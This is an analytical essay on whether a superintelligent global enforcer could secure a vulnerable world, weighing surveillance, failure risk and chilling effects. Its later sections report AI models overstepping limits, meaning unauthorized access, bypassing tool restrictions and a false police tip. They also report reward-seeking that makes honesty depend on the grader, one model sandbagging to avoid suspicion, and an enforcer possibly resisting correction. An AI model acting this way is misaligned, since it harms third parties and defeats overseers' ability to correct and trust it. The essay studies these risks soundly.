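Torres (2019) argues in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that "dual-use" technologies, which have both peaceful and destructive uses, are giving small groups unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars had suggested that states should respond by becoming slightly less liberal and watching their citizens more closely. Torres objects that the same technologies also undermine the state's ability to enforce the law, so people would give up some liberty and still not be safe. Torres concludes that the only plausible way out, as things look now, is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a new social contract. Torres offers this as a reason to work harder on controlling superintelligence, not to put one in charge straight away.

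Bostrom, by contrast, thinks states are quickly getting better at monitoring their own citizens, at least in the physical world, though encryption makes the outlook online less clear. The two views are partly compatible, because a government may see more than ever and still be too slow to prevent an attack. But Torres's argument works only if new technology helps attackers more than it helps the police, which may be true of a pathogen that anyone can make but is not true in general.

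A 2024 proposal for a "Guardian AI" starts explicitly from the vulnerable world hypothesis. It argues that even one existential catastrophe would be too many, so somebody must foresee every such danger, develop defences in advance and watch the whole world without a lapse. It claims that humans are biologically incapable of this, so a superintelligence has to do it. Enhanced humans might also manage, but they would probably come too late. To stay in control, the Guardian would permanently cap the intelligence of every other mind, human or artificial. The proposal also requires people to work out how to align AI with human intentions and to create an institution with authority over every national government, preferably by about 2030. It is odd to expect this of people if, as the proposal claims, they are incapable of policing the world well enough.

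Alexey Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, wants to avoid superintelligence altogether. He assumes that nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe, and he cites Muehlhauser and Salamon's point that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back all the same control problems. So he looks for the simplest AI that could stop anyone from building a superintelligence. His "AI police" would use narrow AI, which relies on large amounts of data rather than general intelligence. It would find people secretly working on forbidden AI and also guard against biological and nuclear threats. As a small-scale precedent, he mentions Palantir software that New Orleans police used to identify potential criminals from their social network activity.

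A worldwide police force needs worldwide authority, even if the AI it uses is modest. In Turchin's scenario, a nuclear superpower uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage and then takes over the world. The advantage might last less than a year, and a government that overestimated it could start a world war. Turchin does not recommend this plan and would much rather see all countries set up a United Nations committee to prevent global risks, though he thinks the AI police could be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence. He also worries that a highly centralized system tends to have a blind spot at its centre, and that corrupt officials could use it for their own ends.

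### The argument in six steps

None of these authors sets out the whole case for a superintelligent enforcer step by step. A strong version would go like this:

1. The vulnerable world hypothesis is true, or likely enough to act on.
2. A vulnerable world can be stable only with near-perfect enforcement everywhere.
3. Human institutions cannot provide such enforcement.
4. A superintelligence can.
5. Nothing less drastic can.
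6. The risks of a superintelligent enforcer are smaller than the risks it would remove.

Therefore people should build one.

The evidence for the first premise is inconclusive. The second holds for a pathogen that needs only one successful attacker, but the standard is lower for weapons that destroy one city at a time. The sixth requires an estimate of how likely the machine is to fail or fall into the wrong hands. Even if all three were true, the conclusion would still depend on the claim, in the middle of the argument, that the enforcer has to be a superintelligence and not just a better police force.

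### Can human institutions do it?

The argument works only if the third premise is true even of human institutions that use AI, such as a police force equipped with it. The premise looks obvious for institutions without AI. If an officer could follow 50 video feeds at once and worked 2,000 hours a year, watching 8 billion people day and night would take 700 million officers, or about one person in eleven. But nobody knows how reliable a good police force that uses AI could become, and the evidence mostly concerns forces without it.

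A better reason for pessimism is that technology may soon change faster than governments can respond. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI will speed up progress so much that institutions will have far less time to deal with serious challenges than they were designed for. Forethought expects that an aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems but not all, partly because some will arrive before it does, so an enforcer could come too late to stop the first black ball.

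The third premise is also hard to combine with the conclusion. Somebody has to install the enforcer, and it is unclear why governments that cannot agree to police a black ball would agree to put a machine in charge of all of them. One possible answer is that they would have to agree only once, whereas an ordinary treaty has to survive every change of government. A treaty with a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a major power would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. But a government that knows it can never leave has much more reason not to join. The alternative is for one country to impose the machine by force, which Turchin compares to starting a war against the whole world.

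### What would a machine add?

The proposals do not distinguish between several advantages that a machine might have over human police. For each advantage, it matters whether the machine would have to be a superintelligence, and whether it would need to make the final decision or could advise human officials instead.

The most obvious advantage of software is that it can watch billions of people without getting tired or bored. This takes many copies of a competent program, but none of them has to be brilliant. A trained technician can recognize that somebody is growing bacteria, so a program with the same knowledge could too. It could then alert an officer, as in the Panopticon.

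Speed is a better reason to take people out of the decision. In the "easy nukes" scenario, somebody can put a bomb together in minutes, so an officer who spends ten minutes reviewing the video may be too late. The machine would have to act first. But a machine can act quickly without being intelligent, as a car's airbag does. It would also need only the power to hold people while officers decided what to do. If it held everyone it flagged for an hour, then with the error rate of one false alarm per person every 2.7 years, the average person would lose about 22 minutes a year. That might be tolerable, but the machine would need robots or remote-controlled locks within minutes of everybody on Earth, and these are much more dangerous to build than cameras.

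The need for speed also depends on the weapon. Making a pathogen would probably take weeks, so officers would usually have time to decide.

A machine might also be hard to bribe or threaten, since it has no family and no use for money, but the same is true of a time lock on a bank vault, which has no intelligence at all. To resist bribery, a police force mainly needs to make sure that no single person can silence an alarm. Suppose one officer in a thousand would take money to ignore a plot. If two officers are picked at random and both must agree to dismiss an alarm, the chance that both are corrupt is one in a million. A record that nobody can delete would also help. A corrupt person who controlled the software could still do great damage, but making the software more intelligent would not obviously prevent that.

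The remaining advantage is that a machine could bind states to their promises. In the "safe first strike" scenario, suppose a government values peace at 10, surviving as the attacker at 8 and being destroyed at 0. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10 × (1 − *q*) and attacking is worth 8, so it will hold back as long as *q* is below 20 per cent. Even a far from perfect inspection system would keep the peace if it reduced *q* from 30 to 10 per cent.

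In this case advice might not be enough, because a frightened government can ignore it. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, send inspectors, and perhaps keep its own arsenal in case anybody tried to rebuild theirs. That institution would need authority, but its strength would come from its arsenal, not its intelligence. Both sides would also have to trust it. A machine might make this easier if their experts could check exactly how it worked, but a program they could check completely would probably be much simpler than a superintelligence.

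Superintelligence would matter most for foresight, which the Guardian AI proposal emphasizes. Human police cannot look for an activity that nobody knows is dangerous. A superintelligence might recognize a black ball before anyone invented it, and might design a vaccine or other defence in advance. Turchin sees a weakness in his own scheme, in that a world government that refused to use more advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers, but using it would mean facing the control problem again.

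A superintelligence could use its foresight to advise officials without commanding the police. But officials might be unable to check its advice. Suppose it warned that a harmless-looking branch of chemistry had to stop, and that explaining why would reveal how to make a weapon. They would be in the same position as the colleagues whom Szilard asked to stop publishing without telling them the reason. Ignoring the warning could lead to a global catastrophe, but if officials always obeyed the machine, it would in practice have final authority.

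This is the strongest case for a superintelligent enforcer, but it is much narrower than the original argument. Foresight may require a superintelligence, while speed and binding commitments require authority. Proponents have to show that one machine should have both superintelligence and authority.

### Who should have the last word?

A supporter of the enforcer could reply that human officials would make it less reliable. Suppose a machine detects 99.99 per cent of plots, but the officer who reviews each case wrongly releases 1 per cent of the plotters. The system would then stop slightly less than 99 per cent of attempts. With 100 attempts a year to release a pathogen, the annual risk of catastrophe would rise from 1 per cent to about 64 per cent.

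That is a good reason not to let one officer decide, but it does not rule out human control. The machine could detain everyone it flagged, and several officers would have to agree before anybody went free. The table assumes that each officer wrongly releases 1 per cent of plotters and wrongly holds 1 per cent of innocent people, and that their mistakes are independent. The last column applies to the 8 million innocent people the software flagged in the earlier example.

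| Officers who must agree to a release | Plotters wrongly released | Innocent people wrongly held | Out of 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 80,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | About 160,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 3% | About 240,000 |

Three officers reviewing the machine's decisions would add almost nothing to its own error rate. But this arrangement would leave some innocent people in detention, and they would need a quick way to appeal. A machine with final authority would detain innocent people too, and they might have nobody to appeal to.

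The calculation is too optimistic because all three officers would be looking at the same evidence. If a superintelligence had selected that evidence and explained it to them, they might all make the same mistake. Human review is therefore most valuable when the machine is simple enough for the officers to understand, or when they have a source of information it doesn't control.

### Could a superintelligence do it?

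Human failure is poor evidence for the fourth premise. People are bad at predicting earthquakes, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligence could predict them reliably.

The available evidence limits how well any system can identify plotters. Plotters are so rare that even a very accurate test flags mostly innocent people. A superintelligence might notice details that other software missed, and it could ask questions or test the air for spores. But if a plotter and a home brewer behaved identically until the last hour, even a superintelligence could not tell them apart from the video. Nobody knows whether better use of the evidence would bring the system up to 99.99 per cent.

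The enforcer would also have to stay ahead of every other AI. When somebody asked how the Nanny would recognize a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison fails if someone under supervision has an AI as intelligent as the Nanny. The Nanny must not raise its own intelligence quickly, so it would have to stop everybody else's AI from catching up for as long as 200 years. The Guardian's permanent cap on other minds is a harsher solution to the same problem.

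### Is there nothing less drastic?

Turchin's AI police count against the fifth premise because they would do most of the surveillance without superintelligence. His scenario is hardly mild, since it also involves conquering the world, but the conquest does not depend on how intelligent the machine is. Governments could set up the same policing without a war if they agreed to use narrow AI together.

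Bostrom also lists much smaller measures, such as tracking important biological materials, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers and making it easier for whistleblowers to report concerns. He warns that these protect against only some possible black balls, and perhaps only for a time. They show that the fifth premise cannot be true of every danger, but they do not refute it.

Whether the enforcer would have to be a superintelligence may depend partly on how many people try to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that human police with narrow AI would stop 99.9 per cent of attempts to release a deadly pathogen, and a superintelligent enforcer would stop 99.999 per cent. With one attempt a year, the annual risk would be 0.1 per cent with the human police and 0.001 per cent with the enforcer, so the human police might be good enough. With 100 attempts a year, the risks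 would be about 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and the enforcer could save civilization. With a million attempts a year, both would almost certainly fail.

The argument therefore depends on the black ball being too dangerous for human police who use AI, but not for a superintelligence. Such black balls may exist, but the hypothesis implies only that some black ball exists, so it gives no reason to expect one of this kind. Rival remedies, including better defences, would further narrow the range of black balls that require a superintelligence.

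### Which vulnerabilities would it address?

An enforcer is best suited to Type-1 vulnerabilities, because the danger comes from individuals and small groups whom the police might intercept. It would be most useful when attackers cannot be deterred but take long enough to prepare that somebody could notice.

A superintelligent enforcer could also deal with a Type-2a vulnerability by disarming states, but only if it were stronger than they were. The period just before it took over would be particularly dangerous. A government that expected a rival to switch on an unbeatable machine next year would have a reason to sabotage the project or attack while it still could. One of Bostrom's examples of a Type-2a vulnerability is a race to build superintelligence, so a race to build the enforcer might create the danger it was meant to end.

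Most Type-2b vulnerabilities do not require preventive policing. In "worse global warming", Bostrom notes, dangerous emissions take time to build up, so governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape. He guesses that saving less than 1 per cent of their income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into some slightly harmful act. An ordinary fine can remove such a temptation. If the act saves 5 per cent of a person's income and the authorities catch half of those who do it, a fine of just over 10 per cent of income will, on average, exceed the saving. Getting every state to impose the fine is harder, and that is a task for global governance.

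Bostrom describes an exception, the "runaway mob", which kills anyone it meets who refuses to join and so keeps growing. An invention that let organized crime grow as easily might require very strong surveillance. Even then, the police would be looking for large groups, which are much easier to find than one person with a test tube.

Policing would do little about Type-0 vulnerabilities, since everybody believes that the fatal experiment is safe. An enforcer could do much more by giving scientific advice. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead given a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's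 leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A superintelligence that could do the ten years' work in a week would have solved their problem without any power over them.

The enforcer could itself be a Type-0 vulnerability. Governments might build it together, without racing each other, in the mistaken belief that it was safe.

### How wide a mandate?

Bostrom's argument supports policing aimed particularly at acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, such as releasing a plague. In a world of 8 billion people, an act would not meet that threshold if 80 million or more did not strongly oppose it.

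The Nanny's limits are much looser than those in Bostrom's version, which requires near-unanimity before the police may suppress an act. Goertzel would let the Nanny intervene unless a strong majority objected, so it could impose a rule that 45 per cent of humanity hated. Ending disease and scarcity may be excellent goals, but the danger of black balls is no reason to give them to the machine that commands the police.

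The Guardian's cap on intelligence goes further beyond the mandate, since it is hard to believe that 99 per cent of people strongly oppose anyone becoming cleverer. Whether the mandate covers a ban on advanced AI research is less clear. Many people openly do such research and many more invest in it, so making it a crime for individuals would fail the 99 per cent test. But Bostrom also wants global governance to be able to regulate races to develop possible black balls. That would support an agreement between states to limit the research, with each state enforcing it at home, but not a machine with a general power to decide what people may invent.

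An enforcer with a narrow mandate may also need less intelligence. A system that only needs to recognize a short list of forbidden acts can be much simpler than one that must work out what humanity wants. It would be easier to test, and people could add an item to the list when they discovered a new danger. But it would miss any danger that nobody had listed.

### Where Bostrom stands

The "subtle enforcer" that Bostrom mentioned in 2005 as one possibility comes closest to these proposals. His later work on governance deals with a different question. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) asks how to govern the arrival of superintelligence, not whether a superintelligence should police everybody else. It considers what is distinctive about a world with superintelligence and derives from this the considerations that should carry extra weight in long-term AI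 policy. The chapter's first version dates from 2016, so it may not reflect what Bostrom has thought since 2019.

The 2019 paper mentions an "AI police force" only in a footnote, as a danger. Bostrom imagines political leaders who would kill a very large part of their own population if it helped them keep power or gain resources. At present, such a massacre would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. A highly centralized AI police force that could suppress any resistance, together with robots that could replace human workers, might remove both obstacles. He adds that the same technology would probably give the leaders less reason to kill, since they could keep power without killing and would have more than enough wealth for everyone.

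## Would building such an enforcer lower the total risk?

The AI police force in Bostrom's footnote is dangerous because of the leaders who control it. A superintelligent enforcer could also cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. It would be another ball from Bostrom's urn of inventions, so anyone who proposes building it has to weigh the danger it would add against the dangers it would remove.

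### The enforcer as a black ball

Whether the enforcer would be a black ball depends on how hard it is to make a superintelligence do what its builders intend. Forethought writes that there is no widely agreed solution to this problem, and that there are reasonable arguments for expecting such systems to take control from humans by default. The enforcer is a black ball if those arguments are right, and it could still be too risky to build even if they are wrong.

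Even without a race, the enforcer could be a Type-0 vulnerability, because years of testing might miss a flaw. Bostrom warns that even a well-intentioned surveillance system might have bugs or design flaws that become apparent only after a period of normal operation. The operators of an ordinary system could repair it. An enforcer might resist repair, because its job is to stop attacks on the world's defences, and an attempt to change its goals could look like an attack.

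The builders of an enforcer might not be able to find out whether it would lower the total risk until they launched it. The first nuclear test posed a similar problem. The physicists who judged that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere admitted in a 1946 report that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so further work was "highly desirable". By then the test had already been carried out, and the atmosphere had not ignited.

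Rivalry could make the enforcer a Type-2a vulnerability by pushing even a careful developer to launch a machine it knows is unsafe. Suppose the leading developer can launch now with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic failure, or spend another year reducing that chance to 5 per cent. If it waits, a less careful rival may launch first, with a 20 per cent chance of failure. If *p* is the chance that the rival launches first, waiting carries a risk of 5 + 15*p* per cent, which is more than 10 per cent when *p* exceeds one third. A developer who cared only about humanity's safety would then launch at once, and the rival might reason the same way.

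A race would probably also make the machines themselves less safe. Bostrom and colleagues expect competing developers to invest less in safety research, to be less willing to accept delays, and to avoid control methods that need extra computing power or reduce performance.

Competitors can also misjudge each other, and a developer who overestimates a rival's recklessness will launch too early. In Bostrom's version of the Manhattan Project, fear of a German bomb might have led its leaders to accept a 1 per cent risk of igniting the atmosphere. But an account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and that this may have made Hitler less keen on the bomb.

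### How safe would it have to be?

Whether building the enforcer would lower the expected loss depends on five quantities:

- *v* is the chance of devastation without the enforcer.
- *r* is the chance of devastation with an enforcer that works.
- *m* is the chance that the enforcer goes catastrophically wrong, including through deliberate misuse.
- *D* is the loss from devastation.
- *C* is the loss from a failed enforcer.

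The three chances cover the same period, such as a century. Without the enforcer, the expected loss is *vD*. With it, the expected loss is *mC* + (1 − *m*)*rD*. Building it lowers the expected loss only if

*m* < (*v* − *r*)*D* / (*C* − *rD*).

Suppose the chance of devastation without an enforcer, *v*, is 20 per cent, and a working enforcer would reduce it to 2 per cent. If a failed enforcer would be exactly as bad as devastation, building one reduces the expected harm as long as the chance of failure, *m*, is below about 18 per cent. If failure would be five times as bad, *m* must be below about 3.6 per cent.

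The evidence on black balls is consistent with very different values of *v*. The table gives the highest acceptable *m* for three of them, assuming that a working enforcer removes nine tenths of the risk in each case.

| Chance of devastation without the enforcer | Failure as bad as devastation | Failure 5 times as bad | Failure 50 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 18% | 3.6% | 0.36% |
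| 50% | 47% | 9.1% | 0.9% |

Someone who thinks an enforcer's failure would be 50 times as bad as devastation should reject an enforcer with a 1 per cent chance of failure, even if they are fairly sure that the world is vulnerable.

The machine could also fail harmlessly, by missing the plots it was supposed to stop. If the chance of this is *f*, the limit on *m* has to be multiplied by 1 − *f*. In the main example, if an enforcer had an even chance of being useless, its chance of catastrophic failure could be no higher than 1.8 per cent, because people would be running the same risk for half the expected benefit.

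### Why could failure cost more than devastation?

If 15 per cent of humanity died, which is enough to count as devastation, the remaining 6.8 billion people could rebuild and change their laws and institutions to prevent another disaster. But a failed enforcer might kill everyone, or rule badly for ever. It would control the means to stop any threat anywhere, so the survivors might have no way of removing it. Other countries are free to oppose a corrupt police force in one country, but a flaw in a worldwide enforcer would probably affect every country at once.

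If we count only the deaths of people now alive, extinction is 6.7 times as bad as the smallest event that counts as devastation. This lowers the limit on *m* to about 2.7 per cent. Anyone who also cares about future generations will set *C* much higher, since extinction or permanent misrule would affect all of them.

But some black balls would kill many more people than the minimum. If half of them killed everyone and the other half killed 15 per cent, the average toll would be 4.6 billion, and an enforcer that killed everyone would be only 1.7 times as bad. The limit would rise to about 10 per cent. The case for the enforcer is therefore much stronger if black balls threaten extinction than if they only just meet Bostrom's definition.

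### The option to wait

The formula compares building the enforcer now with never building it, but people could also build it later. Suppose the 20 per cent risk of devastation is spread evenly over a century, so that waiting ten years carries a risk of about 2.2 per cent. Suppose also that failure is five times as bad as devastation, and that an enforcer built today would have a 3 per cent chance of failing. That chance is below the limit of 3.6 per cent, so building the enforcer today passes the test.

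The expected loss is 0.20*D* if nobody ever builds the enforcer and 0.17*D* if somebody builds it now. If ten years of research would reduce *m* from 3 to 2 per cent, the expected loss from waiting and then building is about 0.14*D*. Waiting is better than building now as long as the research would bring *m* below about 2.6 per cent. Waiting also keeps the choice open, because it may be impossible to get rid of the enforcer once it is built.

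Waiting does other harm too. Under what Bostrom calls the "bleeding world hypothesis", the world is already losing a great deal of value while it waits for better technology, for example because people are dying of old age. About 60 million people die each year, so some 600 million would die during a ten-year delay, half the number that counts as devastation. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who care about their own long-term survival may want superintelligence to arrive fast enough to save them. This is a reason to hurry towards superintelligent machines that do medical research, if they can be made safe, but not towards an enforcer.

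The formula also takes *v* as given, although people could reduce it in other ways. If better defences and ordinary regulation would halve the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, the enforcer has to improve on 10 per cent. With *r* still at 2 per cent and failure five times as bad as devastation, the limit on *m* falls from 3.6 to 1.6 per cent. The formula also omits the harm that even a perfectly reliable enforcer would do to the people living under it.

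### Should superintelligence come first?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could remove many other dangers, so the total risk may be lower if it arrives before them. A civilization that invents cheap weapons of mass destruction first has to survive those weapons and then superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with the weapons.

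Suppose the weapons carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk, and a safe superintelligence would cut the risk from the weapons to 2 per cent. If the weapons come first, the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or about 12 per cent.

This is a good argument if people will eventually build superintelligence anyway, but the comparison may change if they could refrain. Suppose again that a failed superintelligence is five times as bad as devastation. The expected loss is then about 0.6*D* if the weapons come first and 0.52*D* if superintelligence does, but only 0.2*D* if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

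The example also assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If hurrying to build it first raised its risk from 10 per cent to more than about 27 per cent, the total risk would be higher than if the weapons had come first.

The argument also doesn't establish that the superintelligence must be an enforcer, since it might remove some dangers by designing vaccines. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people might prefer a path that gives some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilize the world if a coordination failure threatened human survival. That actor could centralize control of a dangerous technology or monitor everyone who might use it, but it could be a government or an alliance rather than a superintelligence.

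The main objection to getting superintelligence first is that the research leading to it would also speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies. Bostrom and colleagues themselves warn that superintelligence could make it possible to discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) also expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of recipes for ruin, including some that no plausible defence could stop.

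Forethought thinks AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If the 20 per cent risk comes from a century's worth of inventions, most of that risk could come before the enforcer starts work. Suppose the century's progress takes ten years, and the enforcer starts at the end of the seventh. By then the world has run a risk of about 14 per cent. The remaining inventions carry a risk of about 6.5 per cent, so if failure is five times as bad as devastation, the limit on *m* falls from 3.6 to about 1.2 per cent. If rapid invention continued after the ten years, the enforcer would have more to protect against.

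The acceleration may also favour attackers. Forethought expects AI to speed up work that depends on reasoning and simulation more than work that needs slow experiments, such as drug trials. Someone could therefore design a pathogen much faster, while testing a vaccine would take almost as long as before. Forethought also expects drone swarms to become a serious threat, and calculates that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Building a swarm currently costs much less than defending against one.

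Decisions about the enforcer would be just as rushed. Forethought imagines the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A government in a similar hurry could not spend ten years making an enforcer safer.

Nielsen writes that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the dangers of science and technology to future generations. If much of the danger comes from the speed of AI research, slowing that research might reduce the danger without creating an enforcer. Countries would have to cooperate to slow it, but they would also have to cooperate to build the enforcer without a race.

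### How reliable is present AI?

Nobody has built a superintelligent enforcer, so nobody can measure *m*. The closest evidence comes from much weaker systems that companies have allowed to act on their own.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

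In one of them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticized the delay.

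Anthropic attributes most of the misbehaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. This habit would be dangerous in an enforcer, whose task is to stop every catastrophe and whose restrictions are supposed to protect everyone else. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Nobody could do the same to a working enforcer, because it has to act in the world to be useful.

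More serious incidents came to light earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and the company did not discover the fourth case, from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

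These figures give very different failure rates. Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The lower rate is based partly on a huge number of transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to do such harm. But even with one serious failure per 120 million reviews, an enforcer that reviewed each of 8 billion people once a day would fail about 67 times a day. People could correct a wrongful arrest, but they might not be able to correct a mistake that gave the enforcer a reason to disable its overseers.

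### Doing what earns the reward

A model can also behave well in tests for the wrong reason. Companies train models partly by having an automated "grader" score their answers. A model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which looks the same as doing what its developers want as long as the grader rewards that behavior.

To tell these apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues gave models false beliefs about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. They taught some copies that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and taught others the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a coding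 task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought would earn a reward. More training made the problem worse, which counts against the hope that misbehaviour will disappear as AI becomes more capable. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, and a finished product would also have had safety training. But they warn that safety training may only teach such a model what graders reward in particular settings, without changing its goals.

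This flaw would be especially bad in an enforcer. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking models to behave worst where oversight is absent or imperfect, or where overseers no longer have any leverage. A model that satisfies its graders only to avoid being changed has no reason to continue once they can no longer change it. People could retrain the enforcer or switch it off before its launch, but they might not be able to afterwards, so its good behaviour before launch would be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

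### Could engineers look inside?

If behaviour can mislead, engineers might examine the machine's internal workings. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, once hoped to explain these networks completely. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted its main focus from this goal to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The Google DeepMind team made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

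Such tools are becoming more necessary because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already uses monitors based on the models' internal activity, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A superintelligence could presumably do far more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

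Anthropic reports that it has substantially reduced the misbehaviour seen in earlier tests, where models resorted to blackmail, but in newer case studies agents have altered records or hidden a change to computer code. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. However, those models were much weaker than today's and had no authority over the world's police.

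### From today's models to an enforcer

We cannot get a value for *m* from these results. The incidents came from systems with modest abilities, often with safeguards removed, and a future enforcer might work on different principles. Its builders might also have AI assistants that are much better than people at finding flaws. But people can usually notice and correct the mistakes of today's models, and a superintelligence could be much better at hiding its own. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

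The results are much better evidence about whether people could verify that an enforcer was safe enough. People would have to see about 82 independently built enforcers succeed without a catastrophic failure to be 95 per cent confident, from experience alone, that *m* was below 3.6 per cent, but the world would get only one attempt. A trial in a single city would reveal ordinary mistakes, such as false arrests, but not how the machine would behave once nobody could switch it off.

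Engineers would therefore need another reason for confidence, such as a detailed understanding of how the machine chose its actions. They do not understand the models of 2026 that well. Someone who accepts the formula, and thinks failure would be several times as bad as devastation, has good grounds to oppose building an enforcer now. Those grounds would weaken if engineers learned to verify a superintelligence's goals, or if a black ball seemed so close that waiting became the greater risk.

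## What would watching everyone do to a society?

Even an enforcer that never failed would have to watch people closely enough to find the few planning mass murder. The comparison of risks left out how this would affect everybody else. Some of the harm would come from rulers who turned the cameras on their opponents, but much of it would occur even if nobody misused the system.

### Bostrom's list

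Besides despotism, Bostrom worries that a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority could impose itself on every part of life, because people with unusual habits or unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. People who think everything they do is recorded might also become "more guarded and blandly conventional", for fear of an outraged mob or a permanent mark on their résumé. World government would also reduce the variety among states, giving people fewer chances to discover that another way of living works better.

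Majorities have often been wrong about what should be a crime. Until 1967 sex between men was a crime in England and Wales. Men who broke that law in private could still live together, find allies and help change people's minds, which perfect enforcement would have made much harder. An enforcer limited to acts that 99 per cent of people strongly oppose would probably have left these men alone, but their neighbours and employers might not have if its recordings had reached them.

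People would also lose their privacy. Most people would mind a stranger watching them undress, grieve or quarrel with their children, even if the stranger meant well and never told anyone.

False alarms would be a further burden, and they would fall unevenly. With the error rate used earlier, the average person would face one every 2.7 years. Suppose, though, that half of them fell on 1 per cent of the population, such as microbiologists, keen home brewers and people whose illness makes them behave oddly. Each person in that group would have to explain themselves about 18 times a year, and everybody else about once in five years. Some of the group would presumably give up the work or hobby that kept attracting attention.

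### Do people censor themselves?

Lawyers call it a "chilling effect" when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for one among Wikipedia readers after Snowden's disclosures of June 2013. He chose 48 articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The total was more than 81 million. He then fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after.

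Views immediately fell by more than 30 per cent. Two wars in Gaza had drawn many readers to the article on Hamas, and without that article the fall was just under 25 per cent. Views of the other 47 articles had been growing by about 41,000 a month, but afterwards fell by about 26,000 a month.

English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 per cent of its views in the same month, so the disclosures can explain only part of the drop. Penney therefore compared the 30 articles most likely to worry readers with 25 articles on subjects such as security agencies. The 30 worrying articles lost about 26 per cent of their views, while the other 25 showed no significant fall.

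The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the study counted only visits from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to their phones. That gradual shift could account for some of the slow decline, but it can't easily explain the sudden drop, and it should have affected the comparison group too. The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the disclosures, is a more serious complication because it may have brought articles about terrorism readers who would soon have lost interest anyway.

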